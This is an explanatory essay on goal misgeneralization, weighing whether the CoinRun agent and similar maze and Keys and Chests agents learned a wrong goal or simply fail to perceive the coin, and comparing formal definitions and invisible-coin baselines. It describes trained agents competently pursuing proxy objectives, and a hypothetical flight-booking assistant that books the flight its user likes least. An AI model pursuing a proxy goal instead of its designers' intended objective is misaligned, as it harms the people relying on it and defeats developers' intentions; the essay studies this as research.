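# Wrong goal or missing capability: rival readings of the standard goal misgeneralization examples

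## The experiments and the disputed question

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system still acts competently under new conditions, but towards something other than the objective its designers intended. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent, or artificial player, on levels that always had the coin at the far right end, next to a wall. Then they moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally went past the coin to the end of the level.

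Researchers agree about that behaviour. They differ over the fault inside the agent. On the goal reading, the agent could have pursued the coin, and training left it with a different objective, something like "move right". On the capability reading, the agent misses the coin because it does not detect it, has no internal representation of it, or gets its location wrong. (In one of the other experiments the missing ability would be working out how many keys it needs.)

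The usual reading is that the agent learned the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for instance, says the agent learned "go to the end of the level" instead of "collect the coin". In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) argue more generally that a system can receive correct feedback throughout training, keep its skills afterwards, and still use them to pursue an undesired goal.

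The capability reading has no comparable advocates. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) state it most clearly for CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They tried to get an agent to ask for help in unfamiliar situations, and their analysis suggested that its internal state "does not represent the coin at all". For a maze experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, traced an apparent preference for one object to the colour channel through which the agents had learned to detect their target. Both groups still call the failures goal misgeneralization, so researchers seldom argue the two readings directly against each other.

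### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, acts, and sometimes receives a number called the reward. The training algorithm makes actions that led to more reward more likely. This produces a policy, a rule that chooses an action for each observation. In CoinRun, the coin gives a reward of 10 and everything else gives 0, so the reward matches the intended objective exactly. But the reward affects the policy only during training. In nearly all of Langosco and colleagues' tests, the agent has never trained on the changed levels, and nothing corrects it when it runs past a coin.

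The agents learn through Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic algorithm. The actor chooses actions, while the critic estimates how much reward is still to come from the present situation. During training, that estimate helps to judge whether the actor's choices turned out well. Because the critic doesn't choose actions, the actor can do things that the critic rates as poor. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021; jbkjr is Jack Koch's username), an early write-up of the experiments, pointed this out. The actor and critic share a convolutional network, a type of neural network that picks out visual patterns. If this network fails to register an object, neither the actor nor the critic can respond to it.

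The games come from Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games whose levels are generated by a program. The standard training run covered 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps, enough variety that an agent cannot get by on memorized routes. The agent's only input is pixels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek, who started from the same code for their maze work, give the image size as 64 by 64 pixels, shrunk from the 512 by 512 that a human viewer sees. Trinh and colleagues remark that a coin takes up very few of those pixels. The network has no recurrent part and receives no stack of recent frames, so each action depends on the current image alone. These limits make the capability reading somewhat plausible. But the same agents get through difficult levels using the same images, so any failure of perception has to be fairly selective.

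The CoinRun training levels varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. Moving it at test time creates a distribution shift, a systematic difference between training conditions and later ones, and the agent is then operating out of distribution. During training, heading for the right-hand end earns the same reward as heading for the coin, so the reward alone cannot favour either. The right-hand end is a proxy for the intended objective because the two coincide in training but not afterwards. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended objective or that occur more often.

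### The four experiments

The 2022 paper contains four demonstrations on Procgen games, each with its own mismatch between training and test.

- CoinRun: the coin is always at the right-hand end in training, and anywhere accessible in the test.
- Cheese in the corner: a mouse learns to reach cheese that is always in the upper right corner of a maze, and the test puts the cheese in random places.
- Line against gem: the mouse learns to reach a yellow diagonal line, and the test offers a yellow gem and a red line.
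- Keys and Chests: the agent earns reward for opening chests, each of which uses up a key; chests outnumber keys two to one in training, and keys outnumber chests two to one in the test.

For each experiment, Langosco and colleagues propose a behavioural objective, meaning the objective that the agent's observed behaviour appears to optimize. The four are reaching the right-hand end of the level, reaching the upper right corner, reaching the yellow object and gathering keys. They accept that other objectives might fit the same behaviour, but consider it enough for their purposes that a plausible proxy exists.

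Under the capability reading, the missing ability differs between experiments. In one it is spotting a small coin, and in another it is recognizing a line in an unfamiliar colour. In Keys and Chests the agent can presumably see both kinds of object, so the missing ability would be closer to counting. A conclusion about one experiment therefore does not carry over to the others.

### A doubt already present in the 2022 paper

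Langosco and colleagues write in their introduction that an agent trained with the coin in a fixed position "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere" and might competently go to the wrong position. In the next sentence, they classify this as goal misgeneralization. But failing to recognize a coin sounds like a failure of perception, which is normally considered a capability.

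Elsewhere the same researchers do count perceptual trouble as a capability generalization failure, in which a system loses the skills that its task needs. Their conference slides give the example of a CoinRun agent whose observations Langosco and colleagues corrupted by changing the contrast. Shah and colleagues give a similar example, in which they turned an agent's view of a 3D world upside down and the agent got stuck near the top of the map. In that case the whole image is wrong and the agent no longer acts competently. On the capability reading of the moved-coin experiment, the agent has lost track of a single object and everything else still works. Someone watching the screen would have trouble telling this agent from one that detects the coin and heads elsewhere anyway.

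Part of the difficulty lies in how the 2022 paper divides the ground. Capabilities, in its rough scheme, correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward function. Knowing a coin when one appears fits neither comfortably. An agent called PlaNet, which Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use to explain what an internal goal could be, helps to show the gap. PlaNet plans its actions with three learned models:

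- a representation model, *q*(*s*ₜ | *o*≤ₜ, *a*<ₜ), which estimates the present state *s* from the observations *o* and actions *a* so far;
- a transition model, *p*(*s*ₜ | *s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁), which predicts the next state;
- a reward model, *p*(*r*ₜ | *s*ₜ), which predicts the reward *r* that a state brings.

Suppose the CoinRun agent worked this way. Its transition model would have to be sound on either reading, since the agent jumps and dodges well. On the goal reading, the fault would be in the reward model, which attaches value to the right-hand end of the level even though the estimated state includes the coin. On the capability reading, the fault would be in the representation model, which leaves the coin out of the estimated state or misplaces it. Both faults can also occur together. If the reward model never receives the coin as input, it can attach value only to what remains, such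 as the wall, and the agent would then both fail to detect the coin and pursue the wrong thing.

The real CoinRun agent has no such labelled parts, so researchers have to infer the fault from behaviour and from activity inside the network. Jacob Hilton, who had earlier studied the inner workings of CoinRun agents, faced the same question in a comment on the post by jbkjr and Langosco. Hilton had "no doubt" that the best description of the agent was that it was trying to get to the end of the level. Hilton also suggested that the coin may have counted for less in the critic's estimates once it had moved, either because the network's coin feature was less active on the changed levels or because the critic gave that feature less weight. Hilton guessed that it was a mixture of both.

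### What depends on the answer

The experiments are still widely used. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, written with guidance from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the coin experiment to explain how misalignment can arise. They write that the agent "ignored the coin", which could mean either that it detected the coin but didn't pursue it or that it never detected the coin. But they first define a misaligned model as one that has acquired goals that conflict with its developers' intentions, so most readers will conclude that the agent learned the wrong goal.

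In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) rely more heavily on the experiments. They call goal misgeneralization studies "the most direct empirical evidence for spontaneous goal emergence", and cite CoinRun, the cheese maze and Keys and Chests. They use these studies to support their thesis that capable models can acquire internal goals that diverge from what developers specified. The studies would be much weaker evidence for that thesis if the agents merely failed to register the coin or the cheese.

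Even *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which explains why sceptics of catastrophic misalignment remain unconvinced, describes the Keys and Chests agent as having "developed the goal of collecting keys" alongside that of opening chests. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) define goal misgeneralization as competent behaviour towards the wrong objective, and try to predict which objects maze agents will choose outside their training conditions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses Keys and Chests as a test bed and counts a low score as goal misgeneralization when the agent keeps enough skill to pursue the proxy. The slogan "capabilities retained, goal wrong" thus also serves as a working criterion in experiments, and it matters whether that criterion can distinguish a wrong goal from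 a missing capability.

The choice of remedy depends on which reading is right. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with a transition model and a reward model. Improving the transition model would probably make the agent more competent in new conditions. But if the reward model has a systematic bias, the same improvement could make matters worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal. The same reasoning can be applied to CoinRun, where the capability reading suggests using sharper images or a network that is better at picking out objects. On the goal reading, those changes might only produce an agent that reaches the right-hand wall more reliably, and the remedy would have to change what the agent pursues.

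We probably can't assume that more capable systems will outgrow a fault of perception. Trinh and colleagues suggest that PPO agents fail to capture things that are not immediately relevant to reward. If the coin always sat beside the wall in training, a larger network trained on the same levels would still earn full reward without picking out the coin. On the capability reading, learning to recognize objects from broader data is more likely to help than making the same agent bigger.

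The readings also imply different levels of harm. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that capably pursues an incorrect objective can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent agent causes only accidents. Shah and colleagues report a small, measured example of harm from a capable agent. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, but it kept following a partner that visited them in the wrong order. It received significant negative reward, while doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

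Some of these distinctions may be less clear outside the laboratory. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found examples of goal misgeneralization only in demonstrations, none in deployed systems, and judged it often hard to distinguish from a failure of capabilities. It also raises the possibility that the internal explanation doesn't matter, because a sufficiently capable system that behaves as if it had the wrong goal is functionally misaligned whatever its internal representations. That is a fair point about the harm a given system can do, but it is less useful for choosing a repair or predicting how the next system will behave, since better perception might fix an agent that can't see the coin and do nothing for one that already sees it.

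## Two definitions and what each counts as a capability

The idea that a system can keep its skills but lose its aim predates the CoinRun experiment. Robustness had usually meant the gap between a system's score on its intended task in training and its score in new conditions. That gap does not distinguish what were later called capability generalization failure and goal misgeneralization, because both produce a low score. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) therefore split robustness into two axes, one for capabilities and one for alignment. On this view, more robust capabilities can be harmful when the objective is wrong, since a competent system may do more damage than a confused one.

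Mikulik conceded that the single number had the advantage of being measurable. Neither of the new axes had an obvious measure, although a commenter suggested one based on how long a fresh system takes to match the old one's performance. Mikulik recommended the two-axis picture as an intuition.

In 2020, Evan Hubinger defined an agent as capability robust if it performs well on its own behavioural objective outside training. To apply this definition to the CoinRun agent, an observer first infers from its behaviour what it seems to be pursuing, which is the right-hand end of the level, and then judges how well it gets there. The agent does this well. Its ability to see or find a coin doesn't count. The coin matters only for a separate property, objective robustness, which depends on how well the inferred objective matches the one used in training.

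### The agent mixture and the device mixture

Langosco and colleagues also judge an agent by the objective it appears to pursue. To make this precise, they compare two kinds of explanation for the path it takes.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) had worked out the method four years earlier. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that people explain some things mechanically and others by their aims. Newton's laws predict a stone's fall better than "it wants to reach the ground", which doesn't explain the path the stone takes. A strong go-playing network is easier to explain by its aim, because the mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal. A thermostat is a borderline case. The paper calls a system a device when a rule from inputs to outputs describes it, and an agent when the description is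 a goal plus the assumption that the system picks actions to serve that goal.

Write τ for the agent's path, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The agent mixture is the probability of that path if the policy is goal-directed, and the device mixture is its probability if the policy is not:

*p*(τ | agent) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) *η*(*R*), summed over reward functions *R*

*p*(τ | device) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) *η*(*d*), summed over devices *d*

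Here *p*(τ | *R*) is the chance that something pursuing *R* would take the path τ, and *p*(τ | *d*) is the chance that the rule *d* would produce it. The weights *η* express how plausible each reward function or device seemed beforehand. Every candidate contributes in proportion to its weight, so an observer does not have to know which goal the agent has.

Langosco and colleagues say that a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if test reward is low and *p*(τ | agent) is greater than *p*(τ | device), on average, for the paths that the policy produces in the new environment. Neither condition concerns what the policy could have done instead. The same quantities also indicate which goal the agent seems to have, since the updated weight of each *R* is proportional to *p*(τ | *R*) *η*(*R*).

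Using the definition requires a model of how a goal-directed system behaves. Requiring perfect behaviour would be too strict, because a single mistake would rule a goal out. Orseau and colleagues instead assume an agent that takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and they average over all values of ε from 0 to 1. Suppose a path has *T* steps, each step has exactly one best action for some goal, and the agent takes it every time. The average probability of the path under that goal is the integral of (1 − ε)ᵀ, which equals 1/(*T* + 1). For twenty steps, that is 1/21. If the prior spreads its weight evenly over 400 possible goals, this goal alone still contributes about 1/8,400 to the path's probability. A system choosing at random among four moves would produce the same path about once in a trillion tries.

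Detours weaken the case for classifying a system as an agent, but they don't necessarily change the classification. Orseau and colleagues steered a marker through a small grid towards a blue balloon, taking 66 steps where 36 would have been enough. They report results as negative log-probabilities, where a lower number means a better explanation, and the agent mixture still explained the path better than the device mixture, by 72.04 to 83.53. A marker that went straight ahead and turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, by 20.09 to 45.55. One might say this marker "wants to avoid walls", but a short rule predicts its orderly behaviour better, so a system can be competent and still count as a device in this sense.

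### The gridworld test

Langosco and colleagues tried the definition on a 20 by 20 grid with four possible moves. They fixed a start square and a goal square to stand for training, and then generated four types of path:

- in-distribution: the shortest path from a random start to the fixed goal;
- goal misgeneralization: the shortest path to the old goal square, although the real goal is now somewhere else;
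- capability failure: random moves for 50 steps from a random start, switching to a memorized route to the goal if the walk happens to cross it;
- robust: the shortest path to the real goal, wherever it is.

| Path | Negative log-probability, agent mixture | Negative log-probability, device mixture | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
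| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The last column follows from the other two by Bayes' rule. Orseau and colleagues give both explanations equal odds at the outset, so

*P*(agent | τ) = *p*(τ | agent) / [*p*(τ | agent) + *p*(τ | device)].

For the capability failure, this is *e*⁻⁷² / (*e*⁻⁷² + *e*⁻⁶⁹), or 1 / (1 + *e*³), which is about 0.05. The table has 0.0674. Rounding accounts for the difference, since an unrounded gap of 2.6 instead of 3 would give nearly that value. For the misgeneralizing path, the gap is 15.9 in the other direction, which makes the agent explanation about eight million times as likely as the device explanation.

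The two verdicts therefore differ a lot in strength. Any particular sequence of 50 random moves has probability (1/4)⁵⁰, and the negative natural logarithm of that is 69.3. So the failed path gets the verdict "device" only because the device mixture explains it about as well as chance does, and the agent mixture slightly worse. Orseau and colleagues got the same pattern from a random walk of 100 steps, with 141.64 for the device mixture and 144.11 for the agent mixture.

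Langosco and colleagues scripted these paths rather than taking them from a trained network, and they designed the misgeneralizing script to match what their trained mouse had done in the mazes. The test shows that the formula can do its intended job of separating a purposeful route from aimless wandering. But the script is programmed to go to the old square and never searches for the cheese, so the numbers would be the same whether the mouse it imitates had failed to notice the cheese or had noticed it and kept going.

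The candidate explanations are also fairly narrow. Each candidate agent knows its own position and heads for some square, while each candidate device detects only the type of cell in front of it. None of the candidates is an agent that seeks the real goal but is mistaken about where that goal is. If such an agent walked to the old square, the calculation would classify it as pursuing the old square. This limit comes more from the gridworld than from the method, because the general framework of Orseau and colleagues allows an agent to have an imperfect model of its environment and revise it as it goes. Their own grid experiments do not use that option either.

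Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. For CoinRun they judge by outcomes instead, so in practice an agent counts as capable if it gets through a level alive. They count a capability failure when the agent dies or gets stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, and they measure this on levels like those in training, where the coin is typically at the end. They count goal misgeneralization when the coin has been moved and the agent misses it but reaches the end.

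### Being capable of the intended goal

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would also cover systems trained without reinforcement learning. They call a model capable of a task in a given setting if quick tuning can get it to perform the task well there, where "quick" is relative to learning the task from scratch. The tuning could be a better prompt or further training on a small amount of data. The model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well without any tuning. The model need not represent the goal internally or have anything like a desire for it.

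On their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when all of the following hold in the test setting:

- the model's capabilities include those necessary for the intended goal;
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The definition from Langosco and colleagues already included low reward and goal-directed behaviour. Shah and colleagues add the requirement that the model be capable of pursuing the intended goal, and they present this as a deliberate correction. If a model cannot pursue the intended goal in the new setting, they would call that a capability generalization failure, even if the model looks purposeful.

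The added condition can change how CoinRun is classified. Suppose the capability reading is right and the agent does not register a moved coin. Its path to the right-hand end is still goal-directed and its reward is still low, so it meets Langosco and colleagues' definition. It meets Shah and colleagues' definition only if a little tuning would get it to collect moved coins. If it would have to learn to find coins more or less from scratch, then CoinRun, the most famous example of goal misgeneralization, would be a capability failure under their definition.

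Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional. They adapted the quick-tuning test from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced the code-writing model Codex. Codex tended to write worse code when a prompt contained subtle bugs than when the prompt was clean. To decide whether this was misalignment, Chen and colleagues set two conditions. The model had to be capable of giving the better output and of distinguishing situations in which the user wants that output from those in which the user wants something else.

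Their second condition is close to a requirement about perception. They also raised the possibility that buggy prompts made the model unable to write good code, but thought this unlikely to be a large factor because the public code in its training data contains plenty of similar mistakes. Shah and colleagues have no separate condition about whether the model can distinguish the relevant situations. They don't strictly need one, since a model that can't distinguish them will presumably fail at the intended task, but the question is easier to overlook without a separate condition.

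Shah and colleagues use three looser requirements to choose examples. The model should behave well in training and badly in deployment without further training. It should have clear capabilities that it visibly retains. It should also score near the optimum on some non-trivial task, so that one can attribute a goal to it. Any clear capabilities can meet the second requirement, which makes it weaker than the formal definition's requirement.

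One of their own examples meets the stricter standard fairly clearly. In Monster Gridworld, an agent earns reward for apples, loses it when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. The researchers trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. After the monsters were gone, the agent kept collecting the now useless shields. It still collected apples, but fewer than an agent trained on long episodes. It also received the grid as layers of symbols instead of a picture, so there was little for it to misperceive. An inability to perceive apples is therefore not a plausible explanation, though in CoinRun it is at least possible that the agent couldn't perceive the coin.

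### The flight-booking assistant

Shah and colleagues apply the quick-tuning test most explicitly to a hypothetical assistant that books flights for a user called Alice and uses no neural network. The assistant scores each flight by a weighted sum of three features (cost, number of stops, and whether it flies at night). It searches for weights that reproduce Alice's past choices, then books the flight with the highest score.

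Alice dislikes cost, stops and night flights, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. In one training example, she chose a non-stop night flight costing 7 units over a night flight with one stop costing 4 and a daytime flight with one stop costing 8. Under her weights, the flight she took scores −10 and the others score −12 and −13. The weights 1, −5 and 2, which describe someone who hates stops but likes expensive night flights, also predict her choice, with scores of 9 for the same flight and 1 and 3 for the others. Both sets of weights also predict her choice in the other training example. The assistant happens to learn the second set, and in the test it books the flight that Alice would like least.

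Shah and colleagues describe what the assistant can do after quick tuning as a thorny question, and they simplify it by letting the tuner set the three weights directly. The assistant is then capable of booking the flight that Alice really wants, because her weights are among the available settings. It is also capable of always picking the most expensive flight, with weights of 1, 0 and 0. It is not capable of minimizing the number of daytime flights, because that would require a feature it doesn't have.

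So a system that lacks the feature for a task is incapable of that task, and a system that has the feature but gives it the wrong weight has the wrong goal. The dispute over the coin is almost exactly about this distinction. If the CoinRun network has a feature for coins wherever they appear and the actor gives it no weight, the goal reading holds. If it has no such feature, then by analogy with the assistant it is incapable. The analogy is imperfect, though, because the assistant's features are fixed, while further training can give a neural network new ones. How quickly training does so is an empirical question.

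### Where perception belongs

Langosco and colleagues' rough scheme puts dynamics on the capability side and reward on the goal side. Neither this scheme nor their formal set-up has a clear place for perception. The reward function takes states and actions as inputs, and a state in CoinRun includes the coin's position. The network has to extract that position from an image before it can apply anything it has learned about dynamics or reward, but the definition has no term for that step. Langosco and colleagues say that capability failures and goal failures are hard to disentangle in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, and they regard reinforcement learning as an improvement because it allows a formal distinction. But an agent that plays from pixels also has to recognize images, so some of the difficulty probably remains.

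Shah and colleagues count perception as a capability, though not quite consistently. In the flight-booking example, they treat a missing feature as a missing capability. But in an appendix they reinterpret some well-known failures of image classifiers as goal misgeneralization. For a classifier that separated wolves from huskies by checking for snow, they list "image feature detection" as the capability, detecting wolves as the intended goal, and detecting snow as the misgeneralized goal. Here the capability is the general skill of picking out features, and the particular feature the classifier looks for is part of the goal. If CoinRun were treated the same way, an agent that detects walls but not coins could count as capable.

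The standard examples of capability failure reveal more about what counts as a capability than either definition does. Langosco and colleagues changed the contrast in CoinRun, and Shah and colleagues flipped the view in the sphere-visiting task. Both changes corrupt what the agent sees but leave the environment and its rewards as they were. The networks presumably still have in their weights whatever they learned about dynamics, but they can no longer connect it to the image. Both groups say that these agents lost their capability, which would be odd if capability meant only an understanding of dynamics. This suggests that they regard seeing as a capability, at least when the whole image is corrupted.

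The sphere-visiting task also shows how a test can make a perceptual explanation less likely. In the version with the misleading partner, the agent's view was intact and its input included its past reward, so it had access to evidence that it was going wrong. A CoinRun agent gets no such signal when it runs past a coin.

Later researchers have mostly set perception aside. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues define a class of training levels on which every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. They treat high scores on these levels, and high proxy scores where the two goals diverge, as evidence that an agent has kept its skills. Their main theory assumes that the policy observes the level itself, and their agents receive a grid of true-or-false values instead of a picture. Brown and Young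 do train on pictures. When they offer a maze agent two objects, they record which one it reaches first and, separately, how often it reaches neither within 200 steps. This distinguishes a failure to reach either object from a preference between them, although an agent that cannot make out one of the objects would still appear to prefer the other.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the two dimensions to agents that plan by setting themselves targets. The dimensions become the agent's competence at reaching targets and the validity of those targets. Some errors fall under both. An agent that wrongly believes it can reach a target has misjudged its own abilities, which also makes it more likely to choose a bad target.

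Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a stricter definition. They call an agent robustly capable if its policy is optimal under every change of conditions being considered. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it is robustly capable at the training objective in training but, in new conditions, is robustly capable at some other objective and does very badly on the original one. They assume that the agent is not mistaken about what it observes, though it can still be wrong about what it has to infer. They illustrate this with two football referees judging whether a player is offside. One trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and makes a bad call when they are wrong, but could not have known better. The other has perfect linesmen but believes that someone has bribed them, and so overrules a correct report. Friedl and colleagues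 call this second mistake a capability failure, because the referee had the information but used a wrong model of the world to interpret it.

How this applies to CoinRun depends on what the agent observes. If it observes the coin's position, the assumption rules out the capability reading. If it observes only pixels, it has to infer where the coin is. When the image is too coarse to show the coin, the agent is like the referee whose linesmen slipped. When the image shows the coin but the network fails to infer its position, the agent is more like the referee who overruled a correct report, and its mistake is a failure of capability.

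## CoinRun: whether the agent's path depends on the coin

If a CoinRun agent is trying to reach the coin, its path should change with the coin's position, or at least depend on whether it can see a coin. Three groups have tested this from behaviour alone by comparing a trained agent with a player that cannot see the coin.

### The game and the moved coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents perform on levels they have not trained on. Touching an obstacle kills the character at once. A level ends when the character dies, when it takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. An optimal player needs between 50 and 500 steps, depending on the level's difficulty.

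The program that generates the levels varies the number of sections, their length and height, and the frequency of obstacles, but it always puts the coin at the end. One type of agent in the 2018 paper, trained on an unlimited supply of these levels, finished about 98% of levels it had not seen before.

Shah and colleagues repeated the moved-coin test with their own agent. Langosco and colleagues had placed the coin anywhere the character could reach. Shah and colleagues instead chose a random horizontal position, in steps of 10% of the level's length, and let the coin fall until it landed on something solid. With either method, the coin will often lie on the route the agent would take anyway, so the agent can collect many coins by accident.

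According to jbkjr and Langosco, the agent takes the coin when it happens to run or jump into it, and otherwise continues to the end of the level. Reaching the end wall doesn't finish the level, so the agent stays there. In the videos Shah and colleagues published, it eventually runs out of time and gets no reward. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) followed the original training recipe and showed their agent jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin is visible behind the agent.

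The agent's behaviour at the end wall is weaker evidence about its goal than it looks. In training, reaching the end meant touching the coin, which ended the episode, so the agent had practically no experience of standing at the wall without a coin beside it. Its behaviour there is therefore untrained, whatever it was pursuing. Its behaviour when it passes a coin halfway through a level is more informative, because apart from the coin, that part of the level looks like the ones it trained on.

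The failure occurred in more than one training run. jbkjr and Langosco also tested a CoinRun agent that other researchers had published, the one Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had analyzed in *Understanding RL Vision*, and it ran past moved coins in the same way. However, Jacob Hilton pointed out in a comment that this agent had trained on an older version of the game, which shows the character's velocity as two small squares in the corner of the image. The modified levels lacked these squares, so they differed from the agent's training levels in more than the coin's position.

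### Four explanations of the same run

At least four hypotheses fit an agent that plays well and runs past the coin:

- Indifference: the agent detects the coin wherever it is, but the coin has no influence on its actions.
- Blindness: the agent does not detect a coin that is away from the end wall.
- Fixed location: the agent acts as if the coin were always at the end, whatever the image contains.
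- Rightward bias: the agent has learned to favour moves to the right, with no particular destination.

| Hypothesis | Effect of making a moved coin invisible | Expected inside the network | Expected if the end wall were not solid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | None | A signal for the coin in any position | Depends on what the agent pursues instead |
| Blindness | None | No signal for a coin away from the wall | Depends on what the agent pursues instead |
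| Fixed location | None | A signal for the end of the level that does the work of a coin signal | The agent stops at the end, or returns to it |
| Rightward bias | None | No particular signal for the coin required | The agent keeps going right |

Indifference fits the goal reading, while blindness and fixed location fit the capability reading, since in those cases the agent either fails to see the coin or gets its position wrong. Rightward bias is harder to classify. Langosco and colleagues treat "move right" as a behavioural objective, which would make it a wrong goal. In their earlier write-up, jbkjr and Langosco called it an "action space proxy", meaning that the agent had replaced the reward with a simple pattern in its own actions rather than with a feature of the image. A habit of pressing one button barely counts as a goal, but the agent also times its jumps and avoids enemies, so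 its policy can't consist only of that habit.

The hypotheses are not exclusive. An agent might have a rightward bias because it never learned to detect coins, or it might detect coins and have the bias anyway. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, which is relevant to the last column of the table, and several groups have looked for a coin signal inside the network. Behaviour with an invisible coin can test only the second column, where all four hypotheses have the same entry, so it can't distinguish between them.

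### Comparing the agent with a player that cannot see the coin

Some comparison of this kind is necessary because raw scores are misleading. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, but that figure alone doesn't show that the agent wants the coin. It has to be compared with the invisible-object baseline, which is how often the agent would have collected the coin without seeing any coins. The three groups estimated this baseline in different ways, and the differences affect what each result can show.

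Armstrong and colleagues wrote a scripted player that chooses at random among running right, jumping right, and moving right and down. It cannot detect coins, enemies or anything else, yet it collected 55.50% of the coins just by heading right. The trained agent did 3.63 percentage points better. If the scripted player ran on as many levels, chance would typically account for only about 0.3 points, so the gap needs another explanation.

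Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent just survives better, having learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, since a player that dies can't collect anything further along the level. To check, they watched the trained agent, which did not seek out the coin and kept moving right, past it. They also show a level in which the agent stays on the left, away from some monsters, and never goes for a coin near them. Taking the coin ends the level, so an agent pursuing the coin could have ignored the monsters once it reached the coin.

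Better survival is a reasonable explanation, but it also means the 3.63 points don't measure the coin's influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scripted player lives long enough to reach the coin's part of the level 75% of the time, and the trained agent 95% of the time. The scripted player would then take 74% of the coins it got near, and the trained agent only 62%. That could happen if random jumping covers more of the space, or if the trained agent's caution takes it around some coins. If the difference in survival were smaller, the trained agent would take the larger share of the coins it got near. The total depends on survival, the shape of the path and any attraction to the coin, and comparison with a scripted player cannot separate them.

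Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline and measure. They calculated how often a policy that acts as if the coin were invisible would hit it by accident, and compared the resulting failure rate with that of their agents. Even the agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level misgeneralized slightly less often than this baseline. They offer no explanation. At face value, the result suggests that the coin weakly attracted the agent.

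The published rates count only runs that miss the coin and reach the end. A rate therefore falls if the agent takes more coins, but also if it dies or gets stuck more often on the changed levels. Deaths on those levels were not measured, so we can't tell from the published rates which of these happened. Armstrong and colleagues noticed that their score differed a good deal from the earlier one. One of the original researchers confirmed to them that the two baselines were different and considered the newer scoring method reasonable.

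The comparison by Shah and colleagues is the cleanest of the three. They ran the same trained agent with the coin visible and with it invisible, so its survival skills and movement habits were identical in both conditions and only the coin's visibility differed. They used 1,000 episodes and averaged over ten training runs, each from a different random start. The agent received nearly identical rewards in the two conditions, and they conclude that it gets its reward by hitting the coin at random on its way to the end of the level.

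"Nearly identical" results could still hide a weak tendency to move toward the coin, like the one Langosco and colleagues may have found. For an agent that takes about half of the coins, chance alone typically shifts the success rate over 1,000 episodes by about 1.6 percentage points, and by less when averaged over ten runs. If the agent usually went for coins it could see, the difference would be large enough to notice.

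Making an object invisible can have a large effect on an agent that relies on it. Hilton and colleagues tested this with buzzsaws, one of the deadly obstacles in CoinRun. Over 10,000 levels, making the buzzsaws invisible raised their agent's rate of failure due to buzzsaws from 0.37% to 32.20%. The same published agent ran past moved coins when jbkjr and Langosco tested it. So it could see well enough to avoid one small object, the buzzsaw, while another, the coin, had little or no effect on its route.

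### Why a difference near zero does not separate the readings

The result from Shah and colleagues rules out the explanation that the agent tries to get the coin but often fails for lack of skill. Such an agent would do worse with the coin invisible, because it would no longer know where to go.

It does not distinguish indifference from blindness. Write *o* for an image that contains the coin and *o*′ for the same image with the coin erased. The network first turns an image into internal features, φ(*o*), and the actor then turns the features into a probability for each action *a*, written π(*a* | φ(*o*)). The two hypotheses put the loss of information at different points:

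- under blindness, φ(*o*) = φ(*o*′), so the coin makes no difference to the features;
- under indifference, φ(*o*) ≠ φ(*o*′), but π(*a* | φ(*o*)) = π(*a* | φ(*o*′)) for every action.

In both cases the agent has the same probability of each action at every step, so it has the same chance of running into the coin. Counting more episodes would make the estimate more precise, but the chances would still be equal. Fixed location and rightward bias lead to the same answer, since under either one the picture of the coin doesn't affect where the agent goes.

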